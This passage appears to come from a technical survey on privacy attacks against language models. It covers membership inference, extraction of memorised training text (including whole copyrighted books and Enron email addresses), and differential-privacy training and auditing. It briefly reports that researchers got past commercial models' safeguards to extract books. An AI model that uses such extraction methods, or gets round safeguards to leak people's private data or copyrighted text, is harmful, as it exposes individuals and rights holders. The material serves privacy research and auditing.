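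Adding up the scores also adds up any bias in them. If the unpublished drafts are rougher than the published articles, every article will look slightly more like a member, and with 950 articles the result may be highly significant but wrong. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), by Jie Zhang and colleagues, argues that data owners usually can't establish the false-positive rate, because they would need to know how the same model would have behaved without their data. An author can get around this by choosing one of 1,000 random codes before publication, putting it in every article, and later checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the other 999. A model that wasn't trained on the articles would rank the chosen code first only one time in a thousand.

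An attacker can also combine records from one person. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, tests whether an attacker can tell if a model was fine-tuned on a given person's writing. The attacker has a few samples by that person, which need not be in the training data, and averages how much better the fine-tuned model predicts them than a reference model does. On some datasets the attack was almost perfect. It worked best on people who had contributed a lot of text or who wrote unlike everyone else. A privacy guarantee that directly limits this attack would have to cover all of a person's text together rather than each document separately.

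### When membership is worth hiding

The genome attack is harmful because it lets an attacker use a genotype they can obtain to learn a diagnosis they could not otherwise learn. Membership inference on a language model does the most harm when it similarly reveals something the attacker could not learn from the text they already have. Suppose a clinic that treats only addiction fine-tunes a model on its patients' messages. Someone who already has one of those messages learns little by confirming that the clinic used it. But an employer with a few of an employee's ordinary emails might use user-level inference to find out that the employee is a patient.

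There is usually no such gap for a public web page. If a developer is known to train on most of the public web, an outsider might already estimate a 95 percent chance that it used a popular page, and certainty would raise that probability by a factor of only about 1.05. The attacker can still learn things mostly about the developer, such as whether it trained on the answers to a test.

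## Verbatim extraction of training text

Attackers can use differencing and reconstruction to infer records that a table does not print, while membership inference only lets them confirm that a known record was in the data. A language model can output the record itself, a kind of disclosure with no close equivalent in published tables. A statistical office can find the cells that describe a single firm by counting the contributors to each cell, but a model developer has no such count and must search for memorised text by experiment.

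### From planted strings to a standard test

Researchers began by planting text. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put random strings, called canaries, into a model's training text. They checked whether the trained model gave a canary a higher probability than other random strings of the same form. Nobody can predict a random string, so only training could explain a clearly higher probability for the canary.

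Two years later, Carlini and another group showed that the problem also affects real text. They extracted hundreds of training sequences word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of them rare or sensitive (Luo, Yu and colleagues, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026).

The usual test now starts with 100 tokens from a training document. The tester gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and has it generate 50 more by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. If the output exactly matches the document's next 50 tokens (the suffix), the suffix counts as extracted. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. It is mainly a tool for auditors, since the tester must already have the document.

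*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains why researchers treat 50 tokens (about 37 words) as the minimum length for a match. A match of a few words may be a common phrase or may have come from the prompt. Each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have continued, so coincidence soon becomes an implausible explanation.

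A single wrong token makes the test fail, so trivial differences can change the result. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, retested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the Pythia models. They used a shorter version of the test, with 32 tokens in each half, and 10 to 20 percent of the sequences failed. Small numerical differences in hardware and software probably caused the failures by changing the model's choice of a few tokens.

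### How many attempts an attacker needs

Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, but most users get text sampled at random from the more likely tokens. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B (2023) with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered version of the next lines, so the standard test recorded no extraction. But the exact lines had a probability of 0.1431, so sampling would produce them about once in seven attempts.

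Probabilistic extraction measures this directly. Multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens gives the probability q that one attempt produces the whole suffix. This takes a single pass through the text and no sampling. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. For at least one success with probability p, an attacker therefore needs

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

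attempts. With q = 10<sup>−5</sup> and p = 0.9, that is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 230,000

The table also gives the average loss per token that corresponds to each q for a 50-token suffix.

| Probability of success in one attempt | Average loss per token | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 0.04 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 2,300 |
| 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.23 | 230,000 |
| 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.97 | 2.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

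Small differences in a model's average loss on a text greatly affect whether an attacker can extract it. An attacker could extract a text with an average loss of 0.04 by typing prompts for an afternoon, but no attacker could extract one with an average loss of 0.97.

Exact matching also misses near-copies, even though a medical history with one comma changed reveals just as much about the patient. In the *Gatsby* example, counting two slightly altered versions along with the exact one raises the probability from 0.14 to at least 0.36. A tester cannot check every near-copy, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Cooper and colleagues therefore search only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close to the original, which gives a lower limit on the true risk. They counted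 a sequence as extractable if q was at least 0.001. With OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 1.42 percent of Wikipedia sequences met this threshold under exact matching, and 2.57 percent met it when near-copies counted. Some sequences that the model could never produce exactly had a probability above 0.85 of appearing in a nearly exact form.

### Whether the model could have written the text anyway

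A high probability does not prove memorisation, since some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) start with a deliberately absurd test, telling a version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1 percent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from outside it, so the first figure is not evidence of extraction.

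Published research can also mistake text that was not in a model's training data for memorised text. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B (2023), the method counted both a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The method therefore cannot establish that Llama 2 memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

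Cooper and colleagues' solution is a matched comparison. The tester collects passages that the model cannot have trained on, called controls, which resemble the training passages in source, format and length. The tester then scores both groups in the same way. With N controls, a candidate passage gets a conformal p-value of

(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

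If the candidate were an unseen passage, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 passages, so its chance of landing in the top 1 percent would be at most 1 percent. A tester who claims memorisation only when the p-value is 1 percent or less will therefore wrongly flag an unseen passage at most 1 percent of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the controls are comparable.

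Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the end of the training period in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Given a 50-token prefix from each passage, the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly by greedy decoding. At 10 tokens it succeeded with 91 of the controls, so every training passage it reproduced gets a p-value of 92/5,001, or 1.84 percent.

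| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from the controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

OLMo 2 reproduced short suffixes of unseen text about 24 percent as often as short suffixes of its training text. Predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the 7.54 percent match rate on training passages, and testing only those passages would have led to all of it being attributed to memorisation. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The short test produces ten times as many matches, but each is much weaker evidence of memorisation.

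Measuring probabilities instead of greedy matches gives similar results. With the false-positive rate set at about 0.1 percent, the probability threshold for counting a suffix as memorised was 0.95 for 10 tokens and about 9 in a million for 50 tokens. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06 percent of the training passages counted as memorised at 10 tokens and 2.64 percent at 50.

Eichin and colleagues' results give another reason to use controls. They followed 32 sequences that Pythia-1B could reproduce although each occurred no more than five times in the training text. The loss on these sequences diverged from the loss on comparable ones within 1,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training. If five copies of a sequence are spread evenly over training, the chance that even one has appeared by then is under 5 percent, so most of the early difference probably came from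 predictability or near-copies. Some of the sequences may have passed the final test for the same reasons.

### Dalenius's question with a substitute for "without"

Dalenius's desideratum compares what can be learned about a person with and without access to the published statistics. Testing whether a model has memorised a passage calls for a similar comparison, between models trained with and without the passage, and an exact answer would mean retraining the model without it. The matched comparison instead uses similar passages that were not in the training data, and assumes that the model's output on them shows what its output on this passage would have been without training on it.

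A developer can use the comparison to establish that a model has memorised a passage, but a low score cannot rule out memorisation. The passage may need a different prompt, or the weights may hold it in a form that this test does not detect.

The result also depends on how closely the controls match the candidates. The Wikipedia controls are newer than the candidates, a mismatch that also misled many early studies of membership inference. If it makes the controls score too low here, predictability explains more than 24 percent of the short matches. Errors can also go the other way. Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from the training data, which made the standard too strict. In one version of the test, removing them raised the share of passages that counted as memorised from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

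The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent should expect about five wrong claims. Keeping the chance of even one wrong claim across all 5,000 below 0.1 percent would take about five million controls.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Dalenius's comparison by testing the same model before and after it trained on certain code. On one set of Python functions, the later version of OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6 percent nearly word for word. But the earlier version had already completed 1.2 percent just as closely, so most of these matches did not depend on the new training.

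An AI agent also checked for functions that the later version had rewritten in different words, by running the original and the rewrite on the same inputs and comparing the results. Across four models, 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions behaved like the original in the later version's rewrite but not in the earlier version's. Text comparison missed more than 90 percent of the functions that this test flagged. A model could therefore leak a company's secret pricing rule without copying any lines, and a test for verbatim extraction would miss it.

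### Passages that a model has memorised but nobody can extract

Cooper and colleagues compared whole books because a single book has no population from which to draw a sample. They paired four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with books the same writers published after training ended. One pair was Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and her 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations of earlier works from the newer books, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then calculated the probability of every 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it, and used the highest probability in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

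The thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. A 50-token passage with an average loss of 1.24 has a probability of 10<sup>−27</sup>, and new prose is rarely more predictable than that. A passage from the older book with a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> would be ten million times as likely as anything in a control book with a threshold of 10<sup>−27</sup>. The table gives the share of each book that lies in at least one passage above the book's threshold, and the share that remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

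| Book | Above the threshold | Above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its threshold. Unlike the Wikipedia test, this test has no known false-positive rate, because each threshold is the highest value in one other book. A different control book might have given a higher threshold. But the shares fall so little when the threshold rises 100,000-fold that a somewhat better control would probably not change the conclusion.

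An attacker could not realistically extract most of these memorised passages. To have a 95 percent chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup>, an attacker would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could recover 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7 percent if near-copies count. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

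The second condition matters more to a privacy officer, because text does no harm if nobody can extract it from the model. But the number of attempts needed depends on the prompt and the extraction method, and someone may find a better method after the developer has released the weights.

### Whole books from open and commercial models

The 50-token test needs a new piece of the true text for every passage, but a model can reproduce some books from the opening alone. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe earlier work in which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from a short prompt. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the same kind of attempt failing on the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths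 produced nothing close to the original.

Ahmed and colleagues tried the same with four commercial models in August and September 2025, overcoming the models' safeguards in some cases. They used eleven copyrighted books and two in the public domain, and supplied only a short piece from the beginning of each. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly word for word and in the right order. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

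| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed. They are also far from typical, since most attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues chose mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94 percent of four books: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel, failed at the start with all four models.

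Grok 3 produced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced none of the book by this measure, although it wrote new scenes with the same characters and events.

Ahmed and colleagues did not know what the companies had trained on, so they inferred memorisation from the length of the matches. As a control, they used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed at the first step. One novel is a small control group, but a model is very unlikely to produce thousands of matching consecutive words by chance. All four models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for later models with different training data or safeguards.

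Shorter matches have caused a dispute. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that leading models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. They counted any run of five or more words that also occurs in the book, and added up these runs over many outputs. Cooper objects that five words, such as "two cups on the table", could easily match by chance, and that the prompts may have supplied some of the words. He adds that Liu and colleagues did not repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training. In 24 of their 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave between 20 and 51 percent, although no single output matched its source passage for more than 20 words in a row.

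A version of the paper does break down the matches by length, although Cooper wrote that the paper gave no such breakdown. In the larger of its two main experiments, 76.6 percent of the counted words were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. The long runs made up roughly 3 percent of an average book, but with GPT-4o they covered 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper is right that the headline figure does not measure memorisation, but Liu and colleagues also found long matches, concentrated in a few books, that coincidence cannot explain.

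### Personal data

The extraction of famous novels is a poor guide to the extraction of private text. Novels are already public, and a model is more likely to memorise them because many copies and quotations appear online. An email address or a diagnosis may appear only once or twice, though it also takes far less capacity to store.

Much of the evidence on personal data comes from the internal emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, which are public and part of many training collections. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports a test in which GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, was prompted 5,000 times with only an empty email header. The prompts named nobody, so the test was a fishing expedition in the 1978 subcommittee's sense. On average over three runs, the model's replies contained 374 different addresses that occur in the Enron emails.

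The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data, because a model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one. An attacker without the training data could instead write to the addresses to see which ones work, but there is no such simple check for a diagnosis.

A model can output a correct email address without having memorised it. Many firms form addresses from employees' names, so a model that has learned a firm's pattern can work out someone's address from their name, even if that person never appeared in its training data. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) argues that such cues in prompts can inflate estimates of memorisation. A guess from the firm's pattern is a population inference, and removing that person's emails from the training data would not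 prevent it.

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) uses decoy addresses as a control, which deals with much of this problem. The researchers further trained three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, on harmless facts that included no personal data. Afterwards the models revealed more of the Enron addresses they had memorised earlier. They never produced any of the decoys, which had not been in their training data, so the increase did not come from better guessing. The models' reasoning ability and tendency to refuse requests hardly changed, and ordinary checks before a release would not have detected the increased leakage. An extraction test is therefore valid only for the exact version of the model tested.

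It is hard to predict which personal details a model will leak. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that how often a personal detail occurred in the fine-tuning data was a poor guide to whether the model had memorised it. In a test on financial documents, Llama 3.2 1B leaked more personal data in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words, leaked substantially less personal data than ordinary models in a comparable test.

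All these tests involve someone trying to obtain training text. Models can also reproduce it for users who have not asked for it, which researchers call regurgitation. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, nobody knows much about how often this happens.

### Why one attack is a poor proxy for the other

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily text can be identified as training data and how easily it can be extracted, although researchers have often assumed that the two go together. They tested the 1,000 pages that LiRA had ranked as most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. They gave their 140-million-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each page and calculated the probability, q, that it would generate the next 50. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract had q = 10<sup>−5</sup>, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts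 for a 90 percent chance of success.

Membership inference depends on how much training on a text lowered the model's loss on it, while extraction depends on how low the final loss is. Three invented texts illustrate how a text can be vulnerable to one attack but not the other. In this example, the loss on each text varies by about 0.05 between training runs.

| Text | Loss if left out | Loss if included | Membership inference | Chance of producing 50 tokens exactly |
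|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual personal story | 3.00 | 2.80 | Succeeds | e<sup>−140</sup> |
| Standard software licence | 0.02 | 0.02 | Fails | 37% |
| Fully memorised email | 3.00 | 0.05 | Succeeds | 8% |

Hayes and colleagues' 713 pages resemble the personal story, which is detectable but not extractable. The licence is the opposite, because the model readily produces the text but would have done so without that particular copy. Only the email is both detectable and extractable.

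A successful extraction that passes a matched comparison is also good evidence of membership, since a model cannot memorise what it has not seen in some form. But successful membership inference does not mean that anyone can extract the text. Even if a clinic's model never outputs a patient's messages, an employer might be able to find out that they were in the training data. A membership attack that does poorly on average does not rule out extraction either. Suppose a model has fully memorised 700 of its 7 million training pages and shows no trace of the rest. An attack that detected all 700 without error would still have an AUC of only 0.50005.

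The experiment tested only one small model, trained on a single pass through its data. A larger model trained repeatedly on many pages may have more pages that are both detectable and extractable. The experiment also tested for extraction only among the pages that the membership attack ranked highest, so it could not find extractable pages that the attack ranked low.

Text that appears many times in the training data can probably be extracted with the right prompt even when a membership inference attack on a single copy fails. Leaving out one of a hundred copies hardly changes the model's loss on the text, so the attack can't detect whether that copy was included.

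## Whether an aggregate guarantee can hold when records are memorised

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of 10,000 patients, one note each, and reports that attackers could extract only 0.01 percent of the notes. That figure is an average over the training set, and it means attackers could still make the model output one patient's note word for word. Differential privacy is also a guarantee about an aggregate, the model computed from everyone's records, but it limits the effect of each record separately.

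### How an average can hide one exposed patient

If the hospital's model has memorised this patient's note in full and kept nothing specific from the other 9,999, the extraction rate of 0.01 percent is still accurate. The average score of a membership attack would also be close to guessing. The hospital could lower the extraction rate to 0.001 percent without helping the patient, by adding 90,000 notes that the model did not memorise.

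The exposed patient is also likely to be atypical. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that models are especially likely to memorise atypical text, which is more likely to be sensitive.

Whether differential privacy would protect such a patient depends on ε and δ, how many copies of the record there are, and how easily someone could have guessed its contents.

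### Limiting the effect of every example

Training lowers the loss by following gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that indicates how to change the weights to predict that example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can have a large effect. Most differentially private training uses a method called DP-SGD, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, set out in a general form:

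1. The program picks a batch at random from the training data.
2. It computes the gradient of each example separately.
3. It clips each gradient, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit. With two weights and a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the result.
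5. It updates the weights and starts again with a new batch.
6. An accounting program works out ε and δ for all the steps together.

After clipping, no example can change the batch total by more than the limit, however strange it is. The developer can therefore set the amount of noise in advance, just as an agency can for a count that one resident can change by at most 1.

Adding up the ε values of the steps gives a valid but needlessly high total. For 100,000 steps at 0.01 each, the sum is 1,000. Accounting programs get much lower totals for two reasons. The first is that each step has fresh noise, so the accidental hints about a record partly cancel out, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps (the square root of 100,000 is about 316). The second is that outsiders don't know which batches contained the record.

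The noise hampers training because the program adds it to every weight. In a model with a billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 per weight has a total length of about 19,400. A batch of 1,024 examples, each clipped to length 1, can pull the weights with a combined length of at most 1,024, far less than the noise. A batch of half a million could in principle outweigh the noise many times over, but only if most of the examples pulled in similar directions. Private training therefore needs very large batches and favours smaller models. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and found that the best size for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Extra computing sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

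### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences in each batch, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. The privacy guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens.

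The training text contains about 12.7 billion such sequences, so each one entered a batch about four times on average. That count also makes δ slightly more than one divided by the number of records, well above the level practitioners usually want. A sampling procedure with the same δ could expose whole records at random, but DP-SGD does not, because the same noise also satisfies guarantees with a smaller δ and a larger ε.

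The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (2025) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's team concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between it and the privately trained model. The gap is widest on general knowledge, as we would expect from Feldman's argument about rare examples, though the noise added in private training lowers the other scores too.

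The team checked for memorisation by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of training text. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This is strong evidence that memorisation is low on average. But if the million had been a simple random sample, finding none would still be consistent with a rate of three in a million, or about 38,000 sequences in the whole training set, and only the formal guarantee covers each of those.

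### The most an attacker can gain from one record

The definition of differential privacy leads directly to a limit on extraction. Consider all the possible trained models from which a certain attack would produce a certain secret. The definition limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of outputs, including this one. If p<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the attack would have succeeded had the record been absent, then

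probability of extraction ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × p<sub>0</sub> + δ

This holds for every attack, including those not yet invented, because the attacker uses only the released model and what they already know. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) established limits of this kind for attackers who know all but one training record. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) extended them to attackers who prompt a language model as often as they like and then submit a list of guesses.

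Suppose a patient's note contains a random nine-digit number that occurs nowhere else. Without the note, one guess succeeds with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>. At ε = 2, the limit with the note is

e<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> + δ ≈ 7.4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + δ

With VaultGemma's δ, that is about 1 in 133 million. An attacker who can check 100,000 candidate numbers, perhaps by entering them on a website, starts from p<sub>0</sub> = 0.0001 and can reach at most 0.00074.

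The limit is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. With ε = 2, if a diagnosis is one of ten equally likely ones, p<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 and the limit is 0.74. To keep the success rate of a single guess at or below 1 percent at the same ε, a secret needs at least 739 equally likely values. Che and colleagues proved that no tighter limit holds in general, because some procedures that satisfy the definition reach this one. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) stresses that the success rate of a reconstruction attack is hard to interpret without the baseline p<sub>0</sub>.

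Differential privacy therefore does allow some memorisation. At ε = 2, a model may produce a sentence 12 percent of the time when trained without a record and 88 percent of the time when trained with it. This rise of 0.76 is the largest possible at that ε, and Che and colleagues express it as tanh(ε/2). But a model trained this way has only a tiny probability of revealing a long random number that appeared in just one protected unit.

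### When a secret has ten copies

Now suppose the patient's number occurs in ten protected units. Removing all ten takes ten steps, and the inequality applies at each. After two steps the limit is

e<sup>ε</sup> × (e<sup>ε</sup>p<sub>0</sub> + δ) + δ = e<sup>2ε</sup>p<sub>0</sub> + δ(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>)

and after k steps it is

e<sup>kε</sup> × p<sub>0</sub> + δ × (e<sup>kε</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

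For ten units at ε = 2, the first factor is e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. The table uses VaultGemma's ε and δ and a single guess at a nine-digit number.

| Protected units with the number | Highest possible chance of extraction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 133 million |
| 2 | 1 in 18 million |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 49% |

With eleven copies, the formula gives a figure above 1, which places no limit on the probability of extraction. Using a longer secret helps only a little, because δ also grows with the number of copies. With thirteen copies, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the formula no longer limits the extraction of a secret of any length. These figures are upper bounds, and the actual risk may be far lower.

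VaultGemma's training data contains copies of this kind. Google sampled documents at random from its sources and used some up to seven times, though documents from most sources were used fewer than three times. Each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee, so a number on one web page could occur in seven units, and a number on two pages in fourteen.

An independent test concentrated on text with many copies. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. In the 50-token test, the models had these match rates:

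| Model | Exact matches | Within a 10% edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact-match rate rose to 9.8 percent. Its rates are about 30 percent lower than those of comparable models, but it also predicts ordinary text less well, which would reduce matches even without privacy protection. Diwan and colleagues did not test unseen passages for comparison, so the model may have predicted some of the matching text without having memorised it.

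One match clearly does not. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, VaultGemma produced the second half correctly. A guess would succeed about once in 10<sup>24</sup> attempts. If the hash had been in only one training sequence, the guarantee would have limited the chance of this to about one in nine billion. The hash was probably in many sequences, in which case the guarantee has not failed. Google's average of zero, the 7.6 percent and the formal guarantee can all be correct.

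A developer who wants to protect secrets with up to ten copies at ε = 2 can train with ε = 0.2 per unit, which requires much more noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, recommends dividing both ε and δ by the number of copies. By the formula above, the developer in this example would have to divide δ by about 29 rather than ten.

### A successful extraction as evidence against a guarantee

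The limit also works in reverse. If an attack extracts a secret with probability s, then

ε ≥ ln((s − δ) / p<sub>0</sub>)

An attack that gets a unique nine-digit number right half the time implies an ε of at least ln(0.5 / 10<sup>−9</sup>), or about 20. A developer who claimed ε = 2 would be wrong, perhaps because of a software error in the clipping or the noise.

A rough estimate of the success rate is enough, because the lower bound on ε depends on its logarithm, which changes slowly. Even at a 5 percent success rate, ε would have to be at least 17.7. A single success can be enough to cast doubt on a claimed ε. Suppose an auditor plants one random number in one unit, trains one model and extracts the number on the first guess. If the claim of ε = 2 were true, the probability of this happening would be below one in a hundred million.

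For this reasoning to work, the auditor must choose the number at random before training, put it in only one protected unit, and make sure it appears nowhere else, including in the data used for any earlier training. Finding an extracted number afterwards is weaker evidence, because the guarantee limits the chance of a leak for each record but does not rule out leaks across the whole dataset. If each of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences contained its own nine-digit number, the guarantee would allow an attacker with one guess per number to get up to about 95 right on average, of which about 13 would be expected from luck alone.

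The number must also be hard to guess. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights at ε = 4 and tested it with planted text, called canaries, of varying predictability. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1 percent of the more predictable canaries, so an auditor who extracted one of those would have learned nothing about the guarantee. Guessing never reproduced the less predictable ones in 39 attempts. The private model revealed no canaries of either kind.

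### Auditing with membership tests

Auditors more often use membership inference, since a model may react to a canary without ever outputting it. In the simplest version, they train many models, half of them with the canary, and see how well a test can tell the two groups apart. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives the lower limit on ε from the rates of true and false positives:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

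This is the extraction formula with "the test detects the canary" in place of "the attacker produces the secret". A similar formula uses the true and false negative rates, and the auditor takes the higher limit.

Suppose a test detects the canary in 200 of 1,000 models trained with it and in 10 of 1,000 trained without it. These rates give ln(0.20 / 0.01), or 3.0. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate, about 17.6 and 1.8 percent, which reduces the result to 2.3. The auditor could then reject a claim of ε = 2 but not one of ε = 3.

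The number of trials limits what a membership audit can establish. Even a test that made no mistakes on 2,000 models could demonstrate an ε of only about 5.6, because finding no false positives among the 1,000 models trained without the record doesn't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.37 percent. Extracting a nine-digit number can demonstrate an ε of 20 because the auditor can calculate the false-positive rate from how the number was chosen, instead of estimating it from trials.

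Training a large language model thousands of times is too expensive, so newer audits plant many canaries in a single run and hold back others for comparison. *UniAud* (2025), which describes one such method, reports that for training with a claimed ε of 4, earlier audits had demonstrated an ε of about 1.3 using only the model's outputs and about 2.2 with access to its internal workings. UniAud exceeded the first figure and came close to the second, with at least a thousand fewer training runs. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used optimisation to find canaries that are easier to detect in image models. These demonstrated a higher ε than ordinary canaries when the claimed ε was large, but at a claimed ε of 1 the noise often hid the difference.

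None of these results refutes the claims tested. When an audit demonstrates 1.3 against a claim of 4, the training may offer more protection than its proof guarantees, or the attack may have been too weak.

The choice of canary strongly affects a privacy audit of a language model. A string of random tokens is easy to distinguish from real text, but a small adapter may be unable to learn it. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write fake emails, with a sampling setting that made unusual words more common. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails and 3,000 of these canaries, and held out another 3,000 for comparison. The membership test measured how much fine-tuning had raised each canary's probability. The reconstruction test gave the model 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether it produced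 the next ten.

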